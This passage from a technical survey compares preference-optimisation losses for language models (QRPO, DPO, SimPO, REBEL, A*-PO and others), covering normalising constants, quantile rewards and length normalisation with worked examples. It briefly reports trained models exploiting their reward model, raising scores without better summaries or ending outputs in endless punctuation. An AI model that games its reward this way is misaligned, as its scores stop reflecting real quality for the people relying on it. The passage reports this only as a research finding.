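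DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The test favoured DRO, which used the reward itself, while KTO received only a label for whether each reward was above the batch average. KTO also did best at the largest of the three KL weights tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

### Estimating the constant before training

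Z(x) depends on the reference policy and the reward but not on the policy being trained, so a developer can estimate it once in advance. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this for mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Their method, A*-PO, draws eight answers per problem from the reference policy and computes

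V̂(x) = β₁ log( average of exp(r/β₁) )

It then trains on the pointwise regression, using V̂(x) as the constant. The estimate uses a large KL weight, β₁ = 1/2, while the training loss uses β₂ = 0.001.

The large β₁ limits the error from unlucky samples. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples contain no correct answer about two-thirds of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The true constant is 0.14 at β = 1/2 but 0.997 at β = 0.001, so the error is about seven times as large at the smaller β.

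A constant computed with β₁ is wrong for an objective that uses β₂. On a problem that the reference policy solves half the time, V̂(x) is about 0.72 with ample samples, which leaves a target of 0.28 for each correct answer. Dividing by β₂ = 0.001 gives a target log-ratio of about 283. The correct log-ratio is 0.69, which doubles the probability of the correct answers. Those answers already hold half of the total probability, so no policy can reach the higher target for all of them.

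A*-PO still trains well because its second stage generates a new answer from the current policy for each update. On the policy's own answers, an error in the constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged. On the MATH dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test when trained with A*-PO, 74.6% with REBEL and 73.2% with GRPO. Training with A*-PO took about half as long as with GRPO. Accuracy levelled off at around eight reference samples per problem. These results support using the precomputed constant to shorten online training, but they are weak evidence for using it on a fixed dataset, where the error no longer cancels.

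In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) move the same regression closer to the offline setting. Their method, OAPL, uses an older copy of the policy to generate a group of answers to each prompt, then uses those answers both as training data and to estimate the constant. The older copy is also the reference policy, so the samples behind the estimate always come from the reference distribution. OAPL refreshes the copy only occasionally, and in the programming experiments it lagged the trained policy by up to about 400 gradient steps. The trained model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, while using about a third as many generated answers. The regression can therefore work with fairly old samples, although OAPL still needs new ones at intervals and updates its reference policy each time.

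*DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems that the reference policy almost never solves. It draws eight answers per prompt from a much stronger model with 235 billion parameters and weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the reference policy to its probability under the stronger model. This technique, called importance sampling, makes the weighted average of exp(R/β) an unbiased estimate of its mean under the reference policy. A small network then learns to predict log Z(x) from the prompt, which smooths out some of the sampling noise. Its predictions stay fixed during online training.

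The ratio of two probabilities for a long answer is a product of per-token ratios and can vary enormously, so eight weighted samples may still give a poor estimate. The small network's error on unseen prompts measures only how well it fits these estimates, so the error can be low even if the estimates are inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues compared DISA with FlowRL, which learns the constant jointly with the policy during online training. DISA's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.5 against FlowRL's 64.8 with one starting model and 33.5 against 33.2 with another, but neither method scored higher on every benchmark. These small differences are consistent with one of their theoretical results. If the error in the constant depends only on the prompt, the expected gradient in online training is still zero at the target policy, although that policy no longer minimises the loss.

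### QRPO changes the reward

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z(x) by converting the reward to one with a known distribution. The quantile reward of an answer is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr( R(x,y') ≤ R(x,y) ),  with y' drawn from π_ref(·|x)

An answer that beats 80% of the reference policy's answers has a quantile reward of 0.8, whatever scale the original reward used.

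If ties are negligible, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any α in that range, an answer has a quantile reward of at most α when its original reward falls in the lowest share α of the reference rewards, and this happens with probability α. The moment generating function of this uniform distribution is a simple integral:

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

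The result contains neither x nor y, so one number serves for every prompt. The loss is

L_QRPO = E[ ( R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

For numerical stability, Matrenok and colleagues leave out the −1 and use log Z_q ≈ log β + 1/β. At β = 0.1, this approximation shifts the target by less than 0.00001.

The offline algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every stored answer with the reward function and record its probability under the reference policy.
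2. Draw n answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them too.
3. Estimate each stored answer's quantile reward as the share of those n scores that do not exceed its own.
4. Minimise the loss on the stored answers by gradient descent.

All text generation happens before training. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on UltraFeedback and 20 on programming problems. These answers can also serve as training data.

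### The threshold and its link to best-of-N

An answer gains probability at the start of training only if its quantile reward exceeds β log Z_q, which is approximately 1 + β log β. Z_q also limits how much any answer's probability can increase. At the optimum, an answer with the maximum quantile reward of 1 is e^(1/β)/Z_q times as likely as before training, or about 1/β times.

| β | Threshold β log Z_q | Share of reference answers above it | Largest increase in an answer's probability | Comparable best-of-N |
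|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | 10 times | N = 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | 100 times | N = 101 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 times | N = 1,001 |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 3,300 times | N = 3,334 |

If the training answers come from the reference policy, QRPO lowers the probability of most of them. At the weights used for chat, between 0.0003 and 0.003, the target is positive for fewer than 2% of these answers. It may be positive much more often for stored answers from a stronger model.

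The last column refers to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The connection comes from a more general version of QRPO that applies a function f to the quantile reward before fitting it. The constant remains the same for every prompt:

Z_f = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

The normalizing constant Z_f is finite whenever f has an upper limit. Choosing f(t) = log t gives Z_f = β/(β + 1), and the quantile t has density (1/β + 1)·t^(1/β) under the optimal policy. The highest of N independent uniform draws has density N·t^(N−1), so the two densities are equal when N = 1/β + 1.

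For plain QRPO, where f(t) = t, the match is approximate. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answers have an average quantile of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the best of 11. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the choice of f matters less as β shrinks, provided f is smooth, increasing, and finite with a positive slope at t = 1. After adjustment for that slope, the KL divergence between the optimal policies for two such functions shrinks at least in proportion to β. In their preliminary experiments, log t did slightly worse than the plain quantile. They attribute such differences to training dynamics, since real training does not reach the optimum.

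Other choices of f can restore a preferred reward shape. The inverse of the normal distribution function turns quantiles back into normally distributed rewards and gives Z_f = e^(1/(2β²)). At β = 0.1 the threshold is again 5, whereas the estimate from ten samples was 1.3. Fixing the reward distribution removes the need to sample its tail, but it also gives every prompt the same distribution, regardless of its real one.

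### Repeated rounds

N rounds at weight β are equivalent to one round at β/N. Matrenok and colleagues use this to argue that large training pipelines should combine a fairly large β with several rounds. The proof requires the reward to stay fixed between rounds, because it multiplies the policy by the same factor, exp(R/β), N times.

The quantile reward changes if each round measures quantiles against its new reference policy. With the logarithmic version at β = 0.1, one round gives the best-of-11 policy. If the second round keeps the original quantiles, the result is the best of 21, the same as a single round at β = 0.05. If the second round recalculates the quantiles, it selects the best of 11 answers that were each the best of 11, which is the best of 121. Repeated QRPO with updated quantiles therefore moves much further from the starting model than the β/N rule predicts, so a developer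 who chose β by that rule would get weaker regularisation than intended.

### What the quantile reward discards

The constant Z_q is exact for the quantile reward but not for the original reward. QRPO therefore solves a different problem exactly, while DRO and A*-PO solve the original problem approximately. QRPO's optimal policy maximises average quantile minus the KL penalty, and can differ a lot from the policy that maximises average reward minus the same penalty.

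QRPO converts each reward to its rank among the reference policy's scores on the same prompt, which discards the distances between rewards. Suppose those scores range from 0.149 to 0.151 on one prompt and from 0.05 to 0.25 on another. The conversion spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so QRPO pushes equally hard on both prompts, even if the differences on the first are only scoring noise. Matrenok and colleagues criticise preference methods for discarding information about the size of rewards. QRPO also discards some of this information, but it keeps an answer's rank among many others, whereas a preference label records a single comparison.

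A given β has the same meaning for every reward model and prompt, so QRPO avoids REBEL's problem with differing reward scales. Even an extremely high score cannot produce a quantile above 1, so outliers distort the fit much less than in REBEL's regression.

The cap becomes a drawback when the training answers are much better than the reference policy's. If two answers both beat everything the reference policy writes, they both get a quantile reward of 1, even if one is much better than the other. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative as the model improves on its reference, and they propose updating the reference between rounds.

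### Estimating a quantile from very few answers

With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile is 1 if the stored answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it scores lower. The "absolute" reward is then the result of one comparison with the starting model. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratio is +2.3 if the stored answer wins or ties and −7.7 if it loses.

This estimate is extremely noisy but has no bias. An answer with a true quantile of 0.5 wins half of its comparisons, and the average of the two targets is −2.7, exactly the target for a quantile of 0.5. More generally, the expected loss for an answer is

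( R_q − β log Z_q − β log( π_θ/π_ref ) )² + R_q(1 − R_q)/n

The second term is the variance of the estimated quantile. It does not depend on the model's weights, so the expected gradient is the same as with the true quantile. Using an estimate of β log Z(x) would change the expected gradient, because the logarithm of a sample mean is too low on average.

The argument concerns averages over many draws of the reference answers, but QRPO draws them once and stores them. A model trained on the same dataset many times could memorise the chance wins and losses. Matrenok and colleagues make only one pass through the data, so each noisy target affects the model once and the errors can average out across similar prompts.

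A small β makes the noise much larger relative to the log-ratios. With one reference answer and β = 0.0003, the target is either +8.1 or −3,325. Having few reference answers also makes the threshold coarse. With three, the estimated quantile can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so at any β up to 0.1 an answer has to match or beat all three to get a positive target. Matrenok and colleagues found in experiments that how much extra reference answers help depends on where the training answers come from.

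### Rewards with many ties

Quantile rewards are uniformly distributed only if the raw rewards rarely tie, so a reward with only two values breaks this condition. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem half the time. Wrong answers then have a quantile reward of 0.5 and correct ones have 1. At β = 0.1, the correct constant for this distribution is 0.93, but the standard formula gives 0.77. The standard loss therefore trains the policy to make correct answers ten times as likely, although they already have half the probability. The target probabilities add up to about 5 instead of 1.

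The effect is worse on problems that the reference policy never solves. If every answer scores zero, each scores at least as high as all the others, so each has a quantile reward of 1. The standard constant then gives every failed answer a positive target. At β = 0.01, the loss pushes the policy to make a stored failure 100 times as likely. The correct constant is exactly 1, which would make the target zero.

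Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values. It uses the reference answers to estimate the probability of each value, then computes Z(x) for each prompt from those estimates. If all the reference answers to a prompt fail, each gets a target of zero. However, the method again requires sampling to estimate Z(x), which varies by prompt. Matrenok and colleagues do not establish how noisy the resulting targets are.

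In the programming task, the share of tests passed is treated as continuous. This is reasonable when programs pass varying numbers of tests, but it fails on problems where most reference programs crash or most pass every test, because many answers then share one score. Ties among the highest scores matter most, since the highest quantiles contribute nearly all of Z_q when β is small.

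## How length normalisation changes the reward

DPO, REBEL and QRPO all score an answer by its log-ratio, a sum over its tokens. SimPO instead uses the average log-probability of the tokens, without a reference policy. Developers have since applied the same averaging to DPO and QRPO. Averaging changes which policy minimises the loss, not just the scale of the score.

### Sums, averages and the mismatch in DPO

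A policy's log-probability for an answer has one term per token:

log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_i log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

No term can be above zero, so the sum usually falls as the answer gets longer. If the terms average −0.5, a typical token probability of 61%, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −50 and a 400-token answer has −200. Meng and colleagues warn against using this sum as the score. When the winning answer is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that answer first. In this example, the 400-token answer matches the 100-token answer's score only when its typical token probability reaches 88%.

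DPO reduces this problem by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability, so every answer starts with a log-ratio of zero. Length still affects how fast the log-ratio changes. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 1 to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer and 4 to that of a 400-token answer.

Meng and colleagues' main complaint about DPO is that its implicit reward depends on a reference policy that isn't used when the model generates text. They argue that generation approximately follows the average log-probability per token, which can rank two responses differently from the implicit reward. Suppose training raises the total log-probability of a 100-token winner from −120 to −115 and lowers that of a 100-token loser from −60 to −80. DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the loser still has the higher average, −0.80 against −1.15. Among the UltraFeedback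 training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward, average log-probability gave the opposite order for almost half.

The disagreement is real, but its effect on answer quality is a hypothesis. Some search procedures rank complete candidates by average log-probability, but in their evaluations Meng and colleagues either sampled one token at a time or took the most probable next token. Neither procedure compares whole answers by their averages.

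### SimPO's loss

SimPO uses the average directly as its implicit reward:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β_S/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β_S/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and β_S is the scale factor that Meng and colleagues call β. The target margin γ is the amount by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's.

Dividing γ by β_S expresses the margin in log-probability per token. This ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 across the four main experimental settings, so to meet the margin, the winner's typical token probability had to be at least 1.13 to 2.2 times the loser's, depending on the setting. The loss keeps falling after the margin is met, as DPO's does for a pair with a unanimous label.

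Meng and colleagues present the margin γ as an addition to the Bradley-Terry model, where a similar term represents home advantage in sport. The home team is known before the match, but SimPO subtracts γ from the score of whichever answer was labelled the winner. If two answers have equal scores and γ = 1.4, the formula gives each a 20% chance of being preferred, although the two chances should add up to 100%. The margin therefore makes sense as a device for training a classifier, but the resulting scores no longer estimate how often judges would prefer one answer over the other.

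### What the gradient does to short and long answers

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Applying the chain rule to SimPO's loss gives

∇L_SimPO = −β_S E[ s_θ · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| ) ]

s_θ = σ( (β_S/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − (β_S/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) + γ )

Removing the reference policy changes only the weight s_θ in the gradient, because π_ref is frozen and has no gradient of its own. In DPO this weight starts at one half for every pair, whereas in SimPO its starting value depends on the gap between the model's average log-probabilities per token for the two responses. With β_S = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, the weight is 0.80 when the two averages are equal and one half when the winner's average is 0.56 higher.

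Dropping the reference model also removes an allowance for text that is hard to predict. DPO can be rewritten as a loss on raw log-probabilities with a separate margin for each pair, β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x). If the winner contains rare names or unusual code, this margin is low or negative, and the winner only has to become more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, so the winner must have a higher average log-probability per token than the loser, even when its words are rarer.

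Dividing by length changes the direction of the update. If the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 400, DPO gives every token the same weight, so the loser contributes four times as many terms to the gradient. SimPO gives each answer the same total weight, so each token of the winner counts four times as much as a token of the loser. Meng and colleagues connect DPO's larger updates on long answers to earlier findings that DPO can exploit length bias.

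The formula also allows a rough comparison of the two scale factors. For a 250-token answer, β_S = 2.5 gives each token a factor of 2.5/250 = 0.01, which is the lowest KL weight that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO.

### An average still depends on length

Averaging does not remove the effect of length, because tokens are not equally predictable throughout an answer. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured much lower log-probabilities for early tokens than for later ones, because the model has less context at the start. Suppose the first 50 tokens average −1.0 and the rest −0.3. A 100-token answer then averages −0.65 and a 400-token answer −0.39. The sum favours the short answer and the average favours the long one, though neither measures quality. Adding predictable text to the end of an answer also raises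 its average.

Xiao and colleagues proposed cutting the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter. Both answers then have the same length k, so SimPO's division only multiplies the score gap by 1/k. Truncation therefore helps test how much the treatment of unequal lengths matters. Before truncation, SimPO led DPO on length-controlled win rate by 7.1 points with a Mistral starting model and 11.1 points with a Llama-3 starting model. After truncation, DPO led by 0.5 points with Mistral and trailed by 5.4 with Llama-3. Unequal lengths seem to explain a good part of DPO's disadvantage in these runs, although truncation also discards text and gives early tokens more influence.

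### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

SimPO can be connected to the KL-regularised objective by treating it as DPO with a uniform reference policy. If π_ref gives every answer the same probability, log π_ref(y|x) is a constant and cancels between the two answers, leaving DPO's loss on raw log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the same loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. The two derivations agree because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals a constant minus the entropy.

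A reference policy that is uniform over whole answers accounts for SimPO's missing reference term, but it leaves the sum of token log-probabilities in place, whereas SimPO divides that sum by the answer's length. A reference policy that is uniform over tokens does not produce the division either. With a vocabulary of V tokens, its log-probability for an answer y is −|y| log V, so the log-ratio gains log V for every token, or about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. This adds a bonus that grows with length.

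Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that the length normalisation and the margin are empirical modifications that do not follow from their derivation. They describe length normalisation as scaling the temperature (their counterpart of β) with answer length. Applying that scaling to the whole inverted equation would turn β log Z(x) into (β/|y|) log Z(x), which no longer cancels between answers of different lengths.

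A uniform reference would also be a poor anchor. Nearly all of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token strings are gibberish. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would put most of its probability on gibberish unless the reward for gibberish were roughly 100 points lower than the reward for a good answer. Preference datasets compare fluent answers with each other, so they contain almost no evidence about the reward for gibberish.

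### What keeps the policy near its starting point

Although SimPO has no KL penalty, Meng and colleagues measured only a small KL divergence from the starting model. They credit a low learning rate, varied preference data, and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without losing prior knowledge. Their learning rates for SimPO ran from 3×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, at least 20 times lower than the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning. They made one pass through the data in batches of 128, which for about 61,000 pairs means fewer than 500 updates.

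A larger scale factor β_S also makes a pair's weight fall faster as the gap grows, as a larger β does in DPO. With β_S = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, the weight drops below 0.1 only when the winner leads by 1.44 per token. With β_S = 10 and γ = 3, the values Meng and colleagues chose for a later Llama-3 experiment, a lead of 0.52 is enough.

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *AlphaPO* that SimPO models stayed close to their starting points. The KL divergence rose during training before levelling off, and more divergence did not reliably bring better answers, so the researchers stress early stopping.

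Experiments with fresh samples suggest that entropy is a weak substitute for a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model and an entropy bonus divided by answer length. No run of the 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the starting model, even at learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸, because the policy raised its reward-model score without writing better summaries. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at the higher rate of 10⁻⁶. The smallest model improved at 10⁻⁷, but about as much without the entropy bonus. Each setting had a single run, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

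Çağatan and Akgün suggest that offline SimPO is more stable because the dataset is fixed and the loss has a margin. The fixed dataset is a plausible explanation, since training on it can't reinforce high-scoring nonsense that the policy generates. The margin is a doubtful one, because a larger margin γ keeps the weight on each pair high for longer, and Meng and colleagues found that raising γ lowered the log-probability of winning answers and eventually made the model degenerate.

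When Meng and colleagues added a supervised loss on the winning answers as an explicit anchor, the model kept more of its mathematical ability but lost about 12 points of length-controlled win rate.

### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer:

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

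The best-known models trained with this loss are Tülu 3, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI. Gupta and colleagues say SimPO inspired the loss's normalisation.

Unlike ordinary DPO, length-normalised DPO reduces to SimPO without its margin when π_ref is uniform over tokens. Each normalised log-ratio is then β times the average log-probability plus β log V, where V is the vocabulary size. The β log V term cancels because it is the same for every answer.

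Meng and colleagues got mixed results when they added length normalisation to DPO, which keeps the reference model. Normalisation raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.9 points in a setting where the preference data had a strong length bias, and lowered it by 5.1 points in another where winners and losers had similar lengths. When both responses in a pair have the same length, dividing by that length only changes the effective β, by an amount that varies from pair to pair. The drop in the second setting may therefore come more from a poorly matched β than from the averaging itself.

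### The policy that length-normalised DPO fits

Whether the loss has a valid optimal policy depends on whether a β that varies with the answer still gives probabilities that sum to one. Suppose votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting every pair exactly then requires

(β/|y|) · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = R(x,y) − c(x)

for some number c(x) that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

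π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (R(x,y) − c(x))/β )

The probabilities cannot be normalised by dividing by an ordinary partition function, because a common factor K would add a length-dependent term, (β/|y|) log K, to the equation. Only c(x) can be adjusted to make them sum to one. Raising c(x) lowers every probability. The sum is at least one when c(x) equals the lowest available reward and at most one when it equals the highest. If answers have a maximum length, exactly one value of c(x) in this range makes the sum equal to one, so a proper distribution exists, though this value has no closed form.

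In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) derive the same equation differently. They define an operator that replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. They apply it to the reference policy, solve the usual KL-regularised problem with the result as the reference, and then reverse the operator. Taking logarithms gives the normalised log-ratio, with a constant that cancels between answers. Their formula for reversing the operator raises each probability to the power |y| and rescales, but omits a constant that must also be raised to that power. This does not affect the loss, which does not depend on the formula.

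The intermediate problem is a strange one. Geometric means compress the difference between a fluent answer and a random string to a modest factor, while random strings outnumber fluent ones astronomically. The averaged reference policy thus gives nearly all its probability to gibberish. A more natural objective has the same solution:

E_{y∼π}[ R(x,y) ] − β Σ_y (1/|y|) · [ π(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − π(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ]

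Each bracket is zero when the two policies give an answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Without the factor 1/|y|, the last two terms cancel when summed over all answers, and the penalty is the ordinary KL divergence. With the factor, the same change in an answer's probability adds a quarter as much to the penalty at 400 tokens as at 100.

Because length normalisation weakens the penalty on changing a long answer's probability, it favours long answers even when length is unrelated to quality. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers have 100 tokens and half have 400, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at both lengths. The optimal policy of the ordinary KL-regularised objective keeps the even split. With length normalisation and β = 10, the threshold c(x) is about 0.89 and the optimal policy gives 86% of its probability to the long answers. A long answer whose reward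 exceeds the threshold by 0.1 becomes 55 times as likely as under the reference policy, while a short one becomes only 2.7 times as likely. So normalisation reduces the influence of long answers on each update but allows their total probability to change much more at the optimum. Real runs stop well before the optimum, so the lengths that trained models produce may depend more on the gradient than on the optimal policy.

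Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the averaging on DPO and IPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a summarisation dataset. The best β rose from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. Both increases are by a factor of 30, which is close to the length of a typical summary in tokens. Models trained with the averaged losses had higher reward-model scores at a given length, but they were also more prone to exploiting the reward model late in training, when their summaries ended in endless punctuation. Grinsztajn and colleagues add that Hugging Face's widely used implementation of IPO averages log-probabilities, although the method's original description does not mention averaging. Published IPO results may therefore come from either version.

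### Length-normalised QRPO

QRPO fits one answer at a time, so it cannot leave c(x) undetermined. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list QRPO among the methods used to train the Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. A length-normalised version replaces β with b = β/|y| everywhere, including inside the constant:

L = E[ ( R_q(x,y) − b log Z_q(b) − b log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )² ],  where Z_q(b) = b( e^(1/b) − 1 )

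QRPO's closed-form solution holds for any positive β, with the constant changing to match, and this is the argument for calling this loss consistent. The argument works for each length separately, but a single policy has to cover all lengths, and its probabilities must sum to one across them.

The total probability of each length stays exactly the same if the quantile reward is independent of length under the reference policy. The quantile rewards of the answers at each length are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z_q(b) is the correct constant for that length. The example above would keep its even split.

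If reward and length are related, the target probabilities can add up to more or less than one. For example, if every 400-token answer scores higher than every 100-token answer, they add up to 1.22 at β = 40 and 1.007 at β = 10. If the short answers score higher instead, the sums are 0.78 and 0.993. The error shrinks because, at a small b, nearly all of the optimal policy's probability goes to answers near the top quantile, and the shares of each length at that quantile must add up to one. Length-normalised QRPO is therefore close to consistent when β is small compared with typical answer length and the mix of lengths changes smoothly near the top of the reward range.

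Even with an exact sum, the policy would not be optimal for the original objective, which uses one β for all answers. At β = 10, a 100-token answer must score higher than about 77% of the reference policy's answers to gain probability, and it can become at most 10 times as likely. A 400-token answer must score higher than 91%, and it can become at most 40 times as likely. Length-normalised DPO applies the same threshold to answers of both lengths.

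### Changing the shape of the score

The logarithm in DPO's score comes from the KL divergence. Since SimPO does not rely on that derivation, its logarithm is a choice that other functions could replace. Gupta and colleagues explore this with AlphaPO. Let m be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|). AlphaPO's score is

r_α(x,y) = β_S · ( 1 − m^(−α) )/α

As α approaches zero, the score becomes β_S log m, which is SimPO's score. The slope of the score with respect to log m is β_S · m^(−α), so a positive α gives more weight to answers with a low average probability. At α = 0.25, an answer with m = 0.25 gets about 19% more weight than one with m = 0.5, whereas SimPO gives both the same weight.

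A large α of either sign makes the gradient vanish for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which acts as regularisation without a reference policy. Gupta and colleagues found that a small positive α worked best. It improved on SimPO's length-controlled win rate by a relative 7% to 10% on Llama-3 and Mistral models with one set of preference labels, and made little difference on Gemma 2. Part of this gain may come from tuning an additional parameter.

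In earlier work, a similar family of scores was applied to DPO without dividing by length, and no value of α did better than zero, which gives standard DPO. This is probably because the probability of a complete answer is so small. It might be e^(−200), and raising that to the power −0.25 gives e^50. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities keeps the score in a range where its shape can be adjusted.

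Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, question giving every token in an answer equal weight. They found that a few tokens account for most of the gradient, and that the model tends to give these tokens low probability. ConfPO therefore averages only over tokens whose probability is below the answer's mean. If 100 of an answer's 300 tokens qualify, each has three times the weight it would have in SimPO, and the other 200 have none. Predictable padding can raise the score only indirectly, by raising the threshold for selection. Yoon and colleagues report better results than SimPO on several models, which suggests that much of an answer's length adds little to the training signal.

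## Worked examples of the targets, and the limits of partial data

DPO, REBEL and QRPO are easiest to compare on a shared reward scale, so the first two examples use quantile rewards for all three. They set β = 0.1, which makes QRPO's threshold β log Z_q equal to 0.77. For DPO, they also assume that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with quantiles as the rewards. This assumption is artificial, because even the best possible answer would then beat the worst in only 73% of votes, but it gives all three methods the same optimal policy.

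### A strong answer and a mediocre one

In a preference dataset that Matrenok and colleagues used, the preferred answers had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. For a pair with exactly these values, QRPO's target log-ratio, (quantile reward − 0.77)/β, is +1.40 for the preferred answer and −3.20 for the rejected one. At the optimum, the preferred answer is therefore 4.1 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one is 0.041 times as likely.

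REBEL fits only the gap between the two log-ratios. Its target is 4.6, the reward difference of 0.46 divided by β. QRPO's targets have this gap, but so do log-ratios of −2 and −6.6, which would mean the better answer had lost 86% of its probability.

DPO's loss is lowest at the same gap, 4.6, if 61.3% of votes favour the first answer. If all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. At a gap of 4.6, DPO's push still has 77% of its initial strength. It drops to 10% only at a gap of 29.4, by which point the relative probability of the two answers has changed by a factor of about 6 trillion.

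Estimating the size of a gap also takes many votes. If n judges compare these two answers, the standard error of the estimated log-ratio gap is about 20.5/√n. About 75 votes would put the first answer ahead by two standard errors. About 420 votes would reduce the standard error to 1, which still leaves the relative probability uncertain by a factor of 2.7. An accurate reward function gives the gap from one score per answer.

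### Two good answers

Now suppose the quantiles are 0.95 and 0.85. QRPO's targets are +1.80 and +0.80, so the first answer should become 6.1 times as likely and the second 2.2 times. REBEL and DPO both begin by lowering the second answer's log-ratio as strongly as they raise the first's. If the two log-ratios moved independently, REBEL would stop at +0.5 and −0.5. The second answer would fall to 61% of its original probability, although the optimal policy more than doubles it.

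The opposite happens for the third pair in the table, where QRPO lowers the probability of both answers, while REBEL and DPO begin by raising the probability of the better one.

| Quantile rewards | QRPO's target log-ratios | REBEL's target gap | Vote share at which DPO has the same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 and 0.45 | +1.40 and −3.20 | 4.6 | 61.3% |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | +1.80 and +0.80 | 1.0 | 52.5% |
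| 0.60 and 0.30 | −1.70 and −4.70 | 3.0 | 57.4% |

More pairs can correct REBEL's error on the second answer. At the start of training, REBEL's push on an answer is proportional to its reward minus its partner's. The 0.85 answer gets −0.10 from its pairing with the 0.95 answer. Pairing it with an average answer at 0.50 as well would add +0.35, for a total of +0.25. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, the correction can come only from what the network learns from other prompts.

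QRPO raises the probability of both good answers only because β is fairly large. At β = 0.01, their targets become −0.4 and −10.4, so QRPO lowers both probabilities, but unlike REBEL it specifies how far each should fall.

### One pair under SimPO and DPO

Comparing SimPO with DPO requires token counts and log-probabilities, because SimPO does not use quantiles or rewards. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −160, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a total of −90. The averages per token are −0.8 and −0.9. With SimPO's scale factor β_S at 2, the scores are −1.6 and −1.8, so the preferred answer scores 0.2 higher. Subtracting a target margin γ of 1 from this difference gives −0.8, and the loss is −log σ(−0.8) = 1.17.

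DPO also needs the reference policy's totals. If these are −162 and −91, the log-ratios are +2 and +1. DPO's margin is then 0.1 × (2 − 1) = +0.1 and its loss is 0.644, slightly below the starting value of 0.693. If the reference total for the preferred answer were −155 instead, DPO's margin would be −0.6 and its loss would be 1.04, while SimPO's loss would not change.

To meet SimPO's margin, the preferred answer's average must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5. Raising only the preferred answer would take its total from −160 to −80. Lowering only the rejected answer would take its total from −90 to −130, half as large a change because the answer is half as long. Both changes are large compared with those the KL-regularised objective produces. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, its optimal policy never raises an answer's log-probability by more than 2.3.

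### Whether relative signals lose information

Matrenok and colleagues argue that an absolute reward contains "strictly more information" than a relative one. A small example shows when this is true. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, each with a 25% probability under the reference policy, with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 3.2%, 8.7%, 23.7% and 64.4%.

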